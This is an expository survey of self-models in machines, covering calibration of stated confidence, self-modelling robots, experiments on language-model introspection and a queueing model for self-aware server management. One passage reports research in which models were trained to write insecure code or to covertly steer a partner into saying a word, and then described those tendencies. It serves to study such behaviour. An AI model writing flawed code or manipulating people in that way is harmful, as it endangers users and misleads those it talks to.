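Suppose a language model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 50, of which 30 are right. The model is ten percentage points too confident at 90% and well calibrated at 60%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, so here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

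The model would have had a calibration error of zero if it had stated 70% confidence in every answer, because it got 70 of the 100 right. But a user could not then tell which answers to double-check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of case to show that calibration does not guarantee that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model's original confidence levels give a score of 0.205, slightly better than the 0.210 from always stating 70%.

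*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen real models by asking each of them 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requesting a probability with every answer. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts the models could hardly have known, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guesses at random among four options and states a confidence of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

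Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with Internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different, noting that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, since that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best score to three decimal places. The models that scored worse than random guessing despite reasonable accuracy support the conclusion better.

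Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call calibration a form of "introspective self-description", because the model has to describe its own expected behaviour. In the version they discuss, a model states its chance of answering a question correctly before it tries. Researchers then have it answer the same question many times and compare the stated chance with how often it is right. This comparison requires an outside source of correct answers, so a model can't check its calibration entirely by itself.

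A language model's stated confidence may not come from any such self-knowledge. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is just more generated text, and that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often they themselves are right. However, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the confidence they state corresponds to a separate, almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made it considerably better calibrated.

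The internal estimate therefore describes the model more accurately than the stated confidence does, but it seems to have little influence on the confidence the model states. Users and other software can act only on the stated confidence.

### When a statistic becomes a model

The same mean of 48 ms could appear in a log, on the engineers' dashboard or in the alarm program, but only the alarm program uses it to monitor the shop's own behaviour. If an engineer changed the program's stored mean to 160 ms, a reading of 185 ms would be only 2.1 standard deviations away and would not raise the alarm.

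The mean of past query times is an accurate record if the measurements and arithmetic are correct. Even then, it can be wrong when the software uses it as the expected time for the next query, because the database may have changed. A summary of past behaviour becomes a model when the system uses it to represent something beyond the readings it came from, such as the next reading or the database's usual speed.

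By this standard, the alarm program has a minimal self-model, much like the phone's moisture flag. It only compares a reading with an expectation, and does not have what Lewis and Sarkadi call reflection, which they distinguish from ordinary feedback loops that work at a single level and involve no self-reference. Donyanavard and colleagues similarly distinguish a loop that observes, decides and acts from one with reflection, in which the system has a self-model it can use to predict the results of possible actions.

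Their processor controller is a harder case. For each frequency range, it stores an average frequency setting and two numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to an error. Engineers calculated those two numbers from the fitted model before the controller ran. The two numbers are instructions rather than descriptions, like source code that runs directly. The fitted model is clearly a model of the chip, but its main users were the engineers.

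### When behaviour changes

A summary is useful only while the system behaves much as it did when it collected the data. A gradual change in behaviour is called drift. Donyanavard and colleagues acknowledge that fixed models may lose accuracy when a processor runs different applications, and they plan to update theirs continuously. Estimates of accuracy have the same weakness. A network that had learned to detect night instead of rain could appear well calibrated on photographs like those it was trained on, yet be just as confident when it mistook dry evenings for rainy ones.

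Updating a summary solves this problem, but it can also make a fault count as normal. Suppose a fault in the shop's database makes every query take 185 ms. If the standard deviation stays at 12 ms, the stored mean rises to within three standard deviations of 185 ms after 13 slow queries, and the alarm stops. If the software also updates the standard deviation, the first slow query raises it to more than 40 ms, so the second is less than three standard deviations from the mean and doesn't raise the alarm.

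Slow changes are even harder to detect. If each query takes 1 ms longer than the one before, the stored mean will lag by about 10 ms, which is less than one standard deviation. The database could slow from 48 to 185 ms without raising the alarm. The software could catch this by comparing new readings with a second mean that it never updates. But if the engineers moved the shop to a database that was slower for good reasons, that comparison would raise alarms until somebody reset the second mean.

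The right amount of history depends on which changes the system should ignore. Eight days of data cover a full week, including the weekend, but not an annual sale. Some changes don't matter. For example, the model of the panorama-taking robot still worked in a laboratory with different dimensions and a different floor.

### Correlation and intervention

Even an accurate, up-to-date summary may be a poor guide to what a repair would do. Suppose the shop's software runs extra copies of search when there are many customers. Its records show an average wait of 45 ms with two copies running and 80 ms with four. More copies are correlated with longer waits only because the software adds copies at busy times. If the software treated this correlation as causal, it would shut down copies on a busy evening and make the waits longer.

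The software needs to estimate the effect of an intervention, which here means changing the number of copies and leaving everything else the same. It could do this by choosing the number at random on several equally busy evenings. If the average wait was 140 ms with two copies and 80 ms with four, it could estimate that the extra copies save about 60 ms on such evenings.

Donyanavard and colleagues built their power model by testing how a processor's power responded to changes in its frequency, so the model is suitable for choosing a frequency. It is still limited to the conditions tested, and they found that controller settings designed for one range of frequencies performed poorly in the others. By contrast, in the architecture that Regazzoni and colleagues propose, the part of the vehicle that models its behaviour observes only the results of the control system's commands and has no direct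 access to the commands. It can learn which movements usually follow one another, but that alone doesn't establish what a different command would have done.

Pres and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-description. A property description, such as "My accuracy on math questions is ~70%", summarises many cases. A counterfactual description states how a change in the input would change the model's behaviour, for example that it would refuse one request but not another. A language model could describe its overall accuracy correctly and still be unable to predict which rewording of a question would make it fail.

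The shop's standby database receives no requests, so the software doesn't even have a correlation to use. To test whether the database could handle a busy evening, the software would have to send it queries and time the answers.

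## Self-models learned by robots and language models

A robot can learn about its own body by trying actions and measuring the results. This is useful because engineers usually know a new robot's dimensions but can't predict which part will bend or break in use.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that learned in this way in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). It had four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its software had a list of the robot's parts but no information about how they fitted together. It worked this out as follows:

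1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded its sensor readings.
2. The software built 15 candidate models, each a simulated body made from the same parts. It altered them at random, over and over, and kept the changes that brought the simulated readings closer to the real ones.
3. It searched for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most.
4. The robot made that movement, and the software used the new readings to improve the candidates.
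5. After 16 movements, the software took the most accurate candidate and used it to develop a way of walking in simulation, which the robot then tried on the floor.

Step 3 gets more information from each movement. Suppose two candidates both predict that bending a certain joint will tilt the body by 5°. Bending that joint can't show which is better. If they predict 2° and 15° for another joint, bending that one will show that at least one candidate is wrong. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared this method with versions that chose movements at random, allowing each version the same 16 movements and a similar amount of computing. The version that looked for movements on which the candidates' predictions disagreed found the right arrangement of parts more often.

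The researchers then removed part of one leg. The sensor readings no longer matched the model's predictions, so the software started the cycle again, this time keeping the arrangement of parts and varying their sizes. It arrived at a model with a shorter leg and used that model to develop a new gait, although nobody had programmed a response to this kind of damage.

The robot's model was an explicit simulation, so an engineer could open it and read the length of each leg. The designers had allowed the robot to change only the sizes of parts in the model after the damage, so it might have represented a jammed motor as a leg of the wrong length, or not represented it at all.

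### Body models without a list of parts

Lipson's group later replaced the simulation with neural networks. In *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines* (2019), Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm make about 1,000 random movements and trained a network on the results. The arm then used the network to plan how to pick up and place objects. It succeeded every time when it could check its position against its sensors as it moved, and 44% of the time when it relied on the network alone. When the researchers replaced one section of the arm with a deformed one, the change could be detected from the mismatch between the network's predictions and the sensor readings, and further training corrected the network.

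In *Fully Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2022), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used five cameras to record a robot arm moving for roughly three hours. Their network takes a point in space and the arm's joint angles, and outputs whether the arm occupies that point. To plan a path around a box, the robot can query points inside the box and reject any joint angles that would put part of the arm there. The network has no separate entry for the forearm or its length, although someone could estimate the length by querying enough points. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary camera for a robot to learn a model of itself.

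These networks model only the body. In *Self Model for Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose combining a body model with a memory of where the robot has been and what happened there, predictions such as whether a grasp will succeed, and a module that chooses actions. They rank robots on a scale from L0, where robots only react, to L5, where they have a worldview and can reason about ethics. Their detailed implementation is at L1, where a robot represents its body as fixed, has a short-term memory and can make basic judgements about collisions.

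### Finding a self-model that nobody built

The robots' self-models are easy to find because researchers trained them for a known purpose. Researchers don't build self-models into ordinary language models, so if a language model has one, it is a by-product of training. Ackerman warns in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) that a model's own statements are poor evidence of a self-model.

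A language model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models). The model may say this because its developers trained it to, and with the same training it would say so even if it had a different architecture.

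The model may still hold true information about itself. The description "transformer", like the factory robot's arm lengths, can be part of a self-model if the model uses it, for example to work out how much text it can process at once. An experiment can therefore show that a model has a self-model without showing that it introspects.

Most experiments on language models look for privileged access, which is a system's ability to learn about itself in a way that an outsider with the same behavioural data cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat, but other people have to observe your behaviour or ask you.

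One of the three main ways researchers look for a self-model in a network is to compare the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. If an outsider with the same evidence predicts just as well, the model's success doesn't require inside information.

Researchers can also try to decode the representation, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the model from its activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but it may also have been obvious from the input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found this problem in an earlier experiment, in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. A probe given only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues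 used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, model accuracy fell to about the level expected from always giving the most common label.

The third method is to change the model's activations and check whether its reports change to match. This can establish a causal link between the two, but the change may only push the model towards certain words. In Lindsey's example, a researcher stimulates a pattern for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would have anyway, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word, whether or not anything in the model has registered that it was thinking about love.

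### Predicting its own next word

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the comparison method prominent with *Looking Inward*. They gave models a piece of text and asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" If a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately so that it couldn't write "Fuji" first and read off the letter. The researchers checked each answer against the model's response to the original text in a separate conversation.

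At first the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the commonest answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, with 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. On types of text that this training had not included, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same facts, so that each model had an outsider to compete with:

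| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

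Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved self-prediction. On questions where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so whatever it was using to predict itself had at least partly changed too.

Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour was limited to simple cases, and for the older GPT-3.5 it was only 0.8 percentage points. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to hints or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

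This pattern fits the mechanism Binder and colleagues suggest, in which the model works out its answer internally and then extracts the second letter. Long stories are too much to work out this way in a single step. People do something similar when they decide whether they would find a joke funny by thinking of the joke. If this is right, the model doesn't need stored facts about its habits, because it computes "Fuji" as usual and uses the result as information about what it would say. In the terms used earlier, that use makes "Fuji" a representation of the model's own behaviour, and the prediction is wrong if the model would actually have written "Kenya".

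### Comparison with a near-twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that a model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can simply because the two models are different. GPT-4o and Llama, for example, come from different companies and learned from different data. A near-copy of Llama could predict Llama's answers well by working out its own, without any access to Llama. The paper therefore argues that a fair test has to take similarity into account.

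Their own test covered 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. It used pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model was more likely to produce:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Suppose the sentences are "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and the model gives them log probabilities of −12 and −16. Its direct preference for the first is the difference, 4. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured the probability it gave each answer. If the model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should track them more closely than they track those of a nearly identical model.

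The models could do the task, generally answering the grammar questions correctly, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After Song, Mahowald and Hu controlled for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. A second experiment, on next-word prediction, gave the same result for Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

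A model asked about grammar probably uses what it has learned about English, not information about itself. This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who asked models directly about their own behaviour and trained them to answer. But it means their comparison would be more convincing if the outsider were a near-twin of the model it predicts.

### Newer comparisons

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested recent models without special training on Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 items across four tasks. Models had to predict a particular word of their own response, predict how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which version of a question had produced a given response, and guess a secret word from clues they had written themselves. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models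 predicted them (p = 0.021, so a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real difference).

However, the outsiders had not studied the models they were predicting, so this is a weaker control than the one used by Binder and colleagues. The clue task also adds little evidence, because every model scored above 90% on it. In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's prediction of the decision it would reach after reasoning was closer to that decision than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But asking it to predict a careful answer may just make it answer more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is consistent with this, because asking for a prediction made one layer spread its attention over more of the dilemma.

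Outsiders predict a model's behaviour much better when they have a record of it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Given only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they actually did. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could read a record of their own past behaviour. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. The models' best score at predicting themselves was 0.24, when they saw the exact test questions.

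*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the training comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions about how changes to a prompt would affect the model's answer. Training improved their predictions substantially, but neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it after the same training. The models' small size may be part of the reason, since GPT-3.5 also had almost no advantage in the 2024 experiment. Barez and colleagues reviewed the evidence in November 2026 and concluded that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Their conclusion seems right for predictions of behaviour, where the best evidence still concerns answers of about one word.

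### Inferring a temperature setting

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a high one it picks unlikely words more often. The setting takes effect after the network has finished computing, so the network has no direct access to it.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and at a high one it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents". It judged the setting correctly both times.

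Comșa and Shanahan count it as a minimal case of introspection when a model correctly judges its own sampling temperature from a sentence it has written. Under their definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature influenced the judgement by affecting the sentence. They reject another case, in which Gemini wrote a poem and then described its creative process, including reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of reading aloud, and its account probably imitated what human writers say.

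Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can correctly report that you have a fever, but you haven't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

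They also tested whether models can judge their temperature at all. Four models wrote factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and in both cases they did no better than guessing.

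The estimate could belong to a self-model whether or not it counts as "introspection", since a self-model can draw on evidence that is available to everyone. A model that reliably inferred its temperature from its own sentences and used the result would have a self-model of that setting. The experiments cast more doubt on this, because an estimate that follows the word "crazy" in the prompt and barely responds to the temperature doesn't seem to represent the temperature. Comșa and Shanahan chose their examples to illustrate a definition and did not measure how often such judgements are right.

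### Describing a trained-in tendency

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to behave in particular ways and then asked them to describe themselves. One model learned to prefer risky gambles to safe rewards, and another to write code with security flaws. The training examples never described these behaviours, but the models could describe what they had learned, for example by calling their own code insecure.

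Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced this with open models. They left the original weights alone and trained a very small addition to one layer:

*h* = (*W* + *αBA*)*x*

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W* is its original table of weights and *α* is a fixed scale. *A* is a single row of numbers that reduces the input to one number, and *B* is a single column that turns that number back into a pattern of activity. The addition can therefore shift the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

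This was enough for the models to describe their trained behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risky gambles and 85% about insecure code. The figures were 66% and 56% in two versions of a word game, where the model had learned to get the other player to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word itself. Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the addition with a pattern that was added unchanged to the model's activations for every input, and got similar results. The patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and each produced few correct descriptions of the other behaviour. The models seem to have had separate information about each tendency, with no general ability to describe themselves.

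A constant pattern may not amount to self-description. Pushing a model towards the idea of risk could make it choose gambles and also say "risk" when asked what it prefers, much as activating the idea of love makes it say "love". Song, Mahowald and Hu raise a related worry that ordinary training text may already link insecure code with people admitting to writing it.

Two other results make it less likely that the sceptical explanation covers everything. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave differently under different personas, and the models could describe each persona's behaviour without mixing them up, which a general push towards one idea would not explain. Plunkett and colleagues, whose experiment Lindsey summarises, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices by weighing several factors. For example, a model might have to give a flat's price three times as much weight as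 its view. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. They couldn't have learned the weights from existing text, because the researchers had picked them at random for the experiment.

Even so, the models could have stored a description of the tendency when they learned it, without monitoring themselves as they answer. Such a description would still be a self-model, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the factory robot's arm lengths.

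### Injected concepts

Lindsey's concept injection is meant to test whether a model can report something happening inside it at the time. To get a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then injected the pattern into one layer at a chosen strength. Lindsey told the model that a thought might be injected and asked whether it detected one.

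Lindsey tried 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model can also infer the intrusion from its own odd output. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed the intrusion.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they had not simply made it more agreeable. Random patterns worked less well, leading to a report in only 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength. The prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested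 that the model had noticed the concept.

Outsiders cannot study Claude's activations, but Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through stored results of its earlier processing. The injection barely raised the probability that the model would answer "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

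They also decoded the model's intermediate layers by applying its final step directly to each one. In layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, then fell sharply before the output, so the model had information about the injection that it mostly did not use. When the researchers gave the model a list of nine possible concepts, the decoded signal also identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

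Other results give reason for caution. The injection also made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions it often got wrong anyway, such as whether snakes have eyelids, in one case by 25.8 percentage points. Telling the model, falsely, that someone had altered its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document that had helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

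Singh and colleagues argue that models may be detecting only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is strange" are true in exactly the same cases, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly concludes that models can detect an injection but cannot identify the concept. Qwen's success with "programming" is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, at least when the model has a short list to choose from.

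Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations, which they compare to reflection in programming languages such as 3-LISP. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold could be perfectly reliable without meeting this requirement. The requirement seems reasonable for strong introspection, but it is more than a minimal self-model needs. The phone's moisture flag, for example, is hardly more sophisticated than the threshold rule.

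Some evidence also suggests that the mechanism is not limited to injections. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained a model to report low-level signals arising in its own processing, and found that the model used some of the same components that detect anomalies.

### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence of a self-model, because Lindsey didn't mention injected thoughts to the model. Users of some language models can write part of the model's response, and the model continues as though it had written those words. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted the unrelated word "bread" as its answer. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident.

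The model could have reached this conclusion from the conversation alone, since "bread" made no sense there. To test whether it also used its own earlier activity, Lindsey repeated the experiment but injected the pattern for "bread" before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting the one for "bread" after the inserted word, did not have this effect.

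This suggests that the model keeps some trace of what it was about to say and compares it with what appears in its response. The injection shows that this trace can be wrong, in which case the model identifies someone else's word as its own. The comparison also lets the model distinguish its own words from a user's when both arrive in the same form. This is a small version of the problem of the twenty copies of the search service, where each must identify its own row in the table.

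### Which conditions the results support

The table applies the six conditions to the main experiments. For the language models, "used on itself" includes reporting on itself.

| Result | About the system? | Held by it? | Used on itself? | Errors matter? | Kept up to date? | Tells itself from others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot's model of its body | Yes | Yes | Yes, to walk | Yes, they spoil its gait | Yes, after damage | Not tested |
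| Predicting its own short answers | Yes | Yes, at least while answering | Yes, to report | Yes, in the report | Partly, after further training | Not tested against a near-twin |
| Describing a trained-in tendency | Probably | Yes, in its weights | Yes, to report | Yes, in the report | Learned along with the tendency | Partly, between personas |
| Noticing an injected concept | Yes, though perhaps only that something is unusual | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, in the report | Yes, from moment to moment | Often confuses an injection with the prompt |
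| Disowning an inserted word | Yes, its earlier intention | Yes | Yes, to accept or disown the word | Yes, it accepts a word it did not choose | Yes, from moment to moment | Yes, its words from a user's |
| Judging its own temperature | Doubtful | Yes, while answering | Yes, to report | Yes, in the report | No, it mostly follows the prompt | No advantage over other models |
| Judging grammar | No, about English | Yes | No | Not as errors about itself | Not applicable | No |

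The robot depends on its self-model far more than the language models depend on theirs. It has no other way to plan a gait, so a bad self-model makes it fall over. In most of the language-model experiments, the model uses the information only to answer a researcher's question, and a model that correctly describes its code as insecure still writes insecure code.

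## Systems that combine the two kinds

The shop's graph records that search calls the database but not how often, and its alarm program stores how long queries take but not which component sends them. A system can hold both kinds of information in one model by attaching measurements to the graph. Each node has numbers about a component, such as how much work the database does per query, and each link has numbers about a relation, such as how many queries search sends per request. Software can use such a model to predict the effect of an untried change.

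### The shop on a busy evening

The gateway normally receives 40 requests a second. Suppose the engineers want to know how the database would cope with 46. According to the graph, only search and checkout call the database, and measurements supply the traffic on those two links:

- Search receives 80% of the requests, or 32 a second, and makes 2 queries for each, so it sends 64 queries a second.
- Checkout receives the other 8 requests a second and makes 5 queries for each, so it sends 40.

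The database therefore receives 104 queries a second. If it handles one at a time and each takes 8 ms of work on average, it is busy for 832 ms of every second, so its utilisation (the proportion of time it is busy) is 83.2%.

Queries also have to wait for each other. Spinner (2017), in *Self-Aware Resource Management in Virtualized Data Centers*, gives a formula from queueing theory for the average response time, which includes the wait:

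*R* = *D* / (1 − *U*)

Here *D* is the average work per query and *U* is the utilisation. For a single server that takes queries in order, the formula holds if they arrive at random and the work per query follows an exponential distribution, in which most queries are short and a few are long. In the shop, *R* is 8 / (1 − 0.832), or about 48 ms, of which 40 ms is waiting.

The same calculation gives the response time for 46 requests a second. It also shows what would happen if the engineers added a cache, a store of recent results that would halve the number of queries per search:

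| Situation | Queries a second | Utilisation | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 requests a second | 104 | 83.2% | 48 ms |
| 46 requests a second | 119.6 | 95.7% | 185 ms |
| 46 requests a second, with the cache | 82.8 | 66.2% | 24 ms |

With 15% more requests, the average response takes almost four times as long. Above about 48 requests a second, the database could not keep up, and the queue would grow without limit.

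The software needs the graph to work out which traffic the cache would affect. The cache would lower the number on search's link from 2 to 1 and leave checkout's at 5. The database's total traffic doesn't show how much of it comes from search, and past response times don't show the effect of a cache because the shop has never had one. But the graph implies only that the cache would remove some queries, so the software also needs the measurements to work out whether the difference would be noticeable.

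The queueing formula is a third ingredient that somebody had to supply, and it can be checked against measurements. Under its assumptions, the standard deviation of response times equals their mean, 48 ms, but the alarm program stored a standard deviation of 12 ms, so at least one assumption must be wrong for this shop. The formula gets the current average right, but the forecast of 185 ms may be inaccurate.

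### Estimating the work per query

Spinner notes that most systems can't directly observe how much work each request causes. They can calculate it from utilisation and the number of requests completed, which are easier to measure. If the database is busy for 832 ms of every second and answers 104 queries in that time, the average is 832 / 104 = 8 ms per query.

This average may hide a difference between the two kinds of query. Suppose that on a quiet afternoon search still sends 64 queries a second but checkout sends only 20, and the database is busy for 592 ms of every second. Checkout is sending 20 fewer queries and the database is busy for 240 ms less, so each checkout query takes 12 ms. The search queries must then take 5.5 ms each. The cache would remove only these shorter queries, so it would help less than predicted in the table. If the database divides its time equally among the queries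 it is working on, the average response at 46 requests a second would be about 37 ms instead of 24 ms.

Real measurements are noisier than this, so software fits its estimates to many intervals at once. Spinner's library, LibReDE, chooses among several estimation methods by checking their predictions against measurements. Spinner and other researchers compared it with Dynatrace, a commercial tool that measures the processor time of individual requests. They used each tool's figures in a model of the same application with 600 simultaneous users. The model's error in predicting processor utilisation was 1.0% with LibReDE and 1.5% with Dynatrace. The model also predicted response times better with LibReDE for two of the three transaction types, but for the third its error was 14.6% with LibReDE and 8.9% with Dynatrace.

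Small errors matter most when a component is almost fully busy. If the true work per query in the shop were 8.4 ms instead of 8 ms, the database could not keep up with 46 requests a second.

### Observe, predict, plan, act

The Dagstuhl organisers' plan for a self-aware system is a loop of four phases, which might work as follows in the shop:

1. **Observe.** The software recalibrates the model from monitoring data. If the database slows down, for example, the software replaces the 8 ms with a new estimate.
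2. **Predict.** The software expects 46 requests a second this evening, and the model predicts a response time of 185 ms, which is over the shop's limit of 100 ms.
3. **Plan.** The software tries out changes on the model. A second copy of search would leave the database with the same 119.6 queries a second, so the software rejects that plan. It then tries the cache, which would bring the response time well below the limit.
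4. **Act.** It turns on the cache in the real shop.

Rainbow chose its repairs by checking measurements against thresholds. The Dagstuhl loop also predicts what a repair will do, so a bad plan can fail in the model without affecting customers.

The second phase depends on a forecast of the load as well as on the model. Huber (2014), in *Autonomic Performance-Aware Resource Management in Dynamic IT Service Infrastructures*, developed a method that chooses among forecasting techniques as the load changes. Huber tested it on hourly page requests to Wikipedia, forecasting up to 12 hours ahead. The median error was 11.6%, compared with 80.7% for a naive forecast. Even an 11.6% error could overload the shop's database, for example if the software expected 46 requests a second and the true figure was 11.6% higher.

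### Testing the loop on a car manufacturer's software

Huber and Spinner worked in the research group of Samuel Kounev, one of the Dagstuhl organisers. Huber tested the group's approach on SPECjEnterprise2010, a standard benchmark that imitates the business software of a car manufacturer. Simulated dealers browse, buy and manage cars, and simulated factories order new ones to be built. The software ran in virtual machines on a cluster of seven servers.

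Other software extracted most of the application model from the running system. The model had 28 components and 63 descriptions of how their services behave, including the probability of each branch and how many times each loop repeats. Huber wrote the models of the users and the hardware by hand. With four application servers, the combined model's prediction error was about 10 to 20% for response times and mostly about 5% for utilisation.

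The controller added processors or virtual machines in the model until every service met its target response time. It then removed whatever it could without breaking a target. Huber applied the recommended configurations to the real system and measured the results:

| Change | Recommended configuration | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth service added | One virtual machine with three processors instead of two | All targets met |
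| Load rises from 2 to 4 times the standard | Two virtual machines | All targets met |
| Load rises from 4 to 6 times | Three virtual machines | Two services too slow until Huber moved the database to a stronger machine |
| Load rises from 6 to 8 times | Four virtual machines | Almost no improvement |
| Load falls from 6 to 5 times | Two virtual machines | All targets met |

When the load fell further, to 4 times the standard, the controller still recommended two virtual machines. Huber tested a smaller configuration, and it missed the targets, which confirmed the recommendation.

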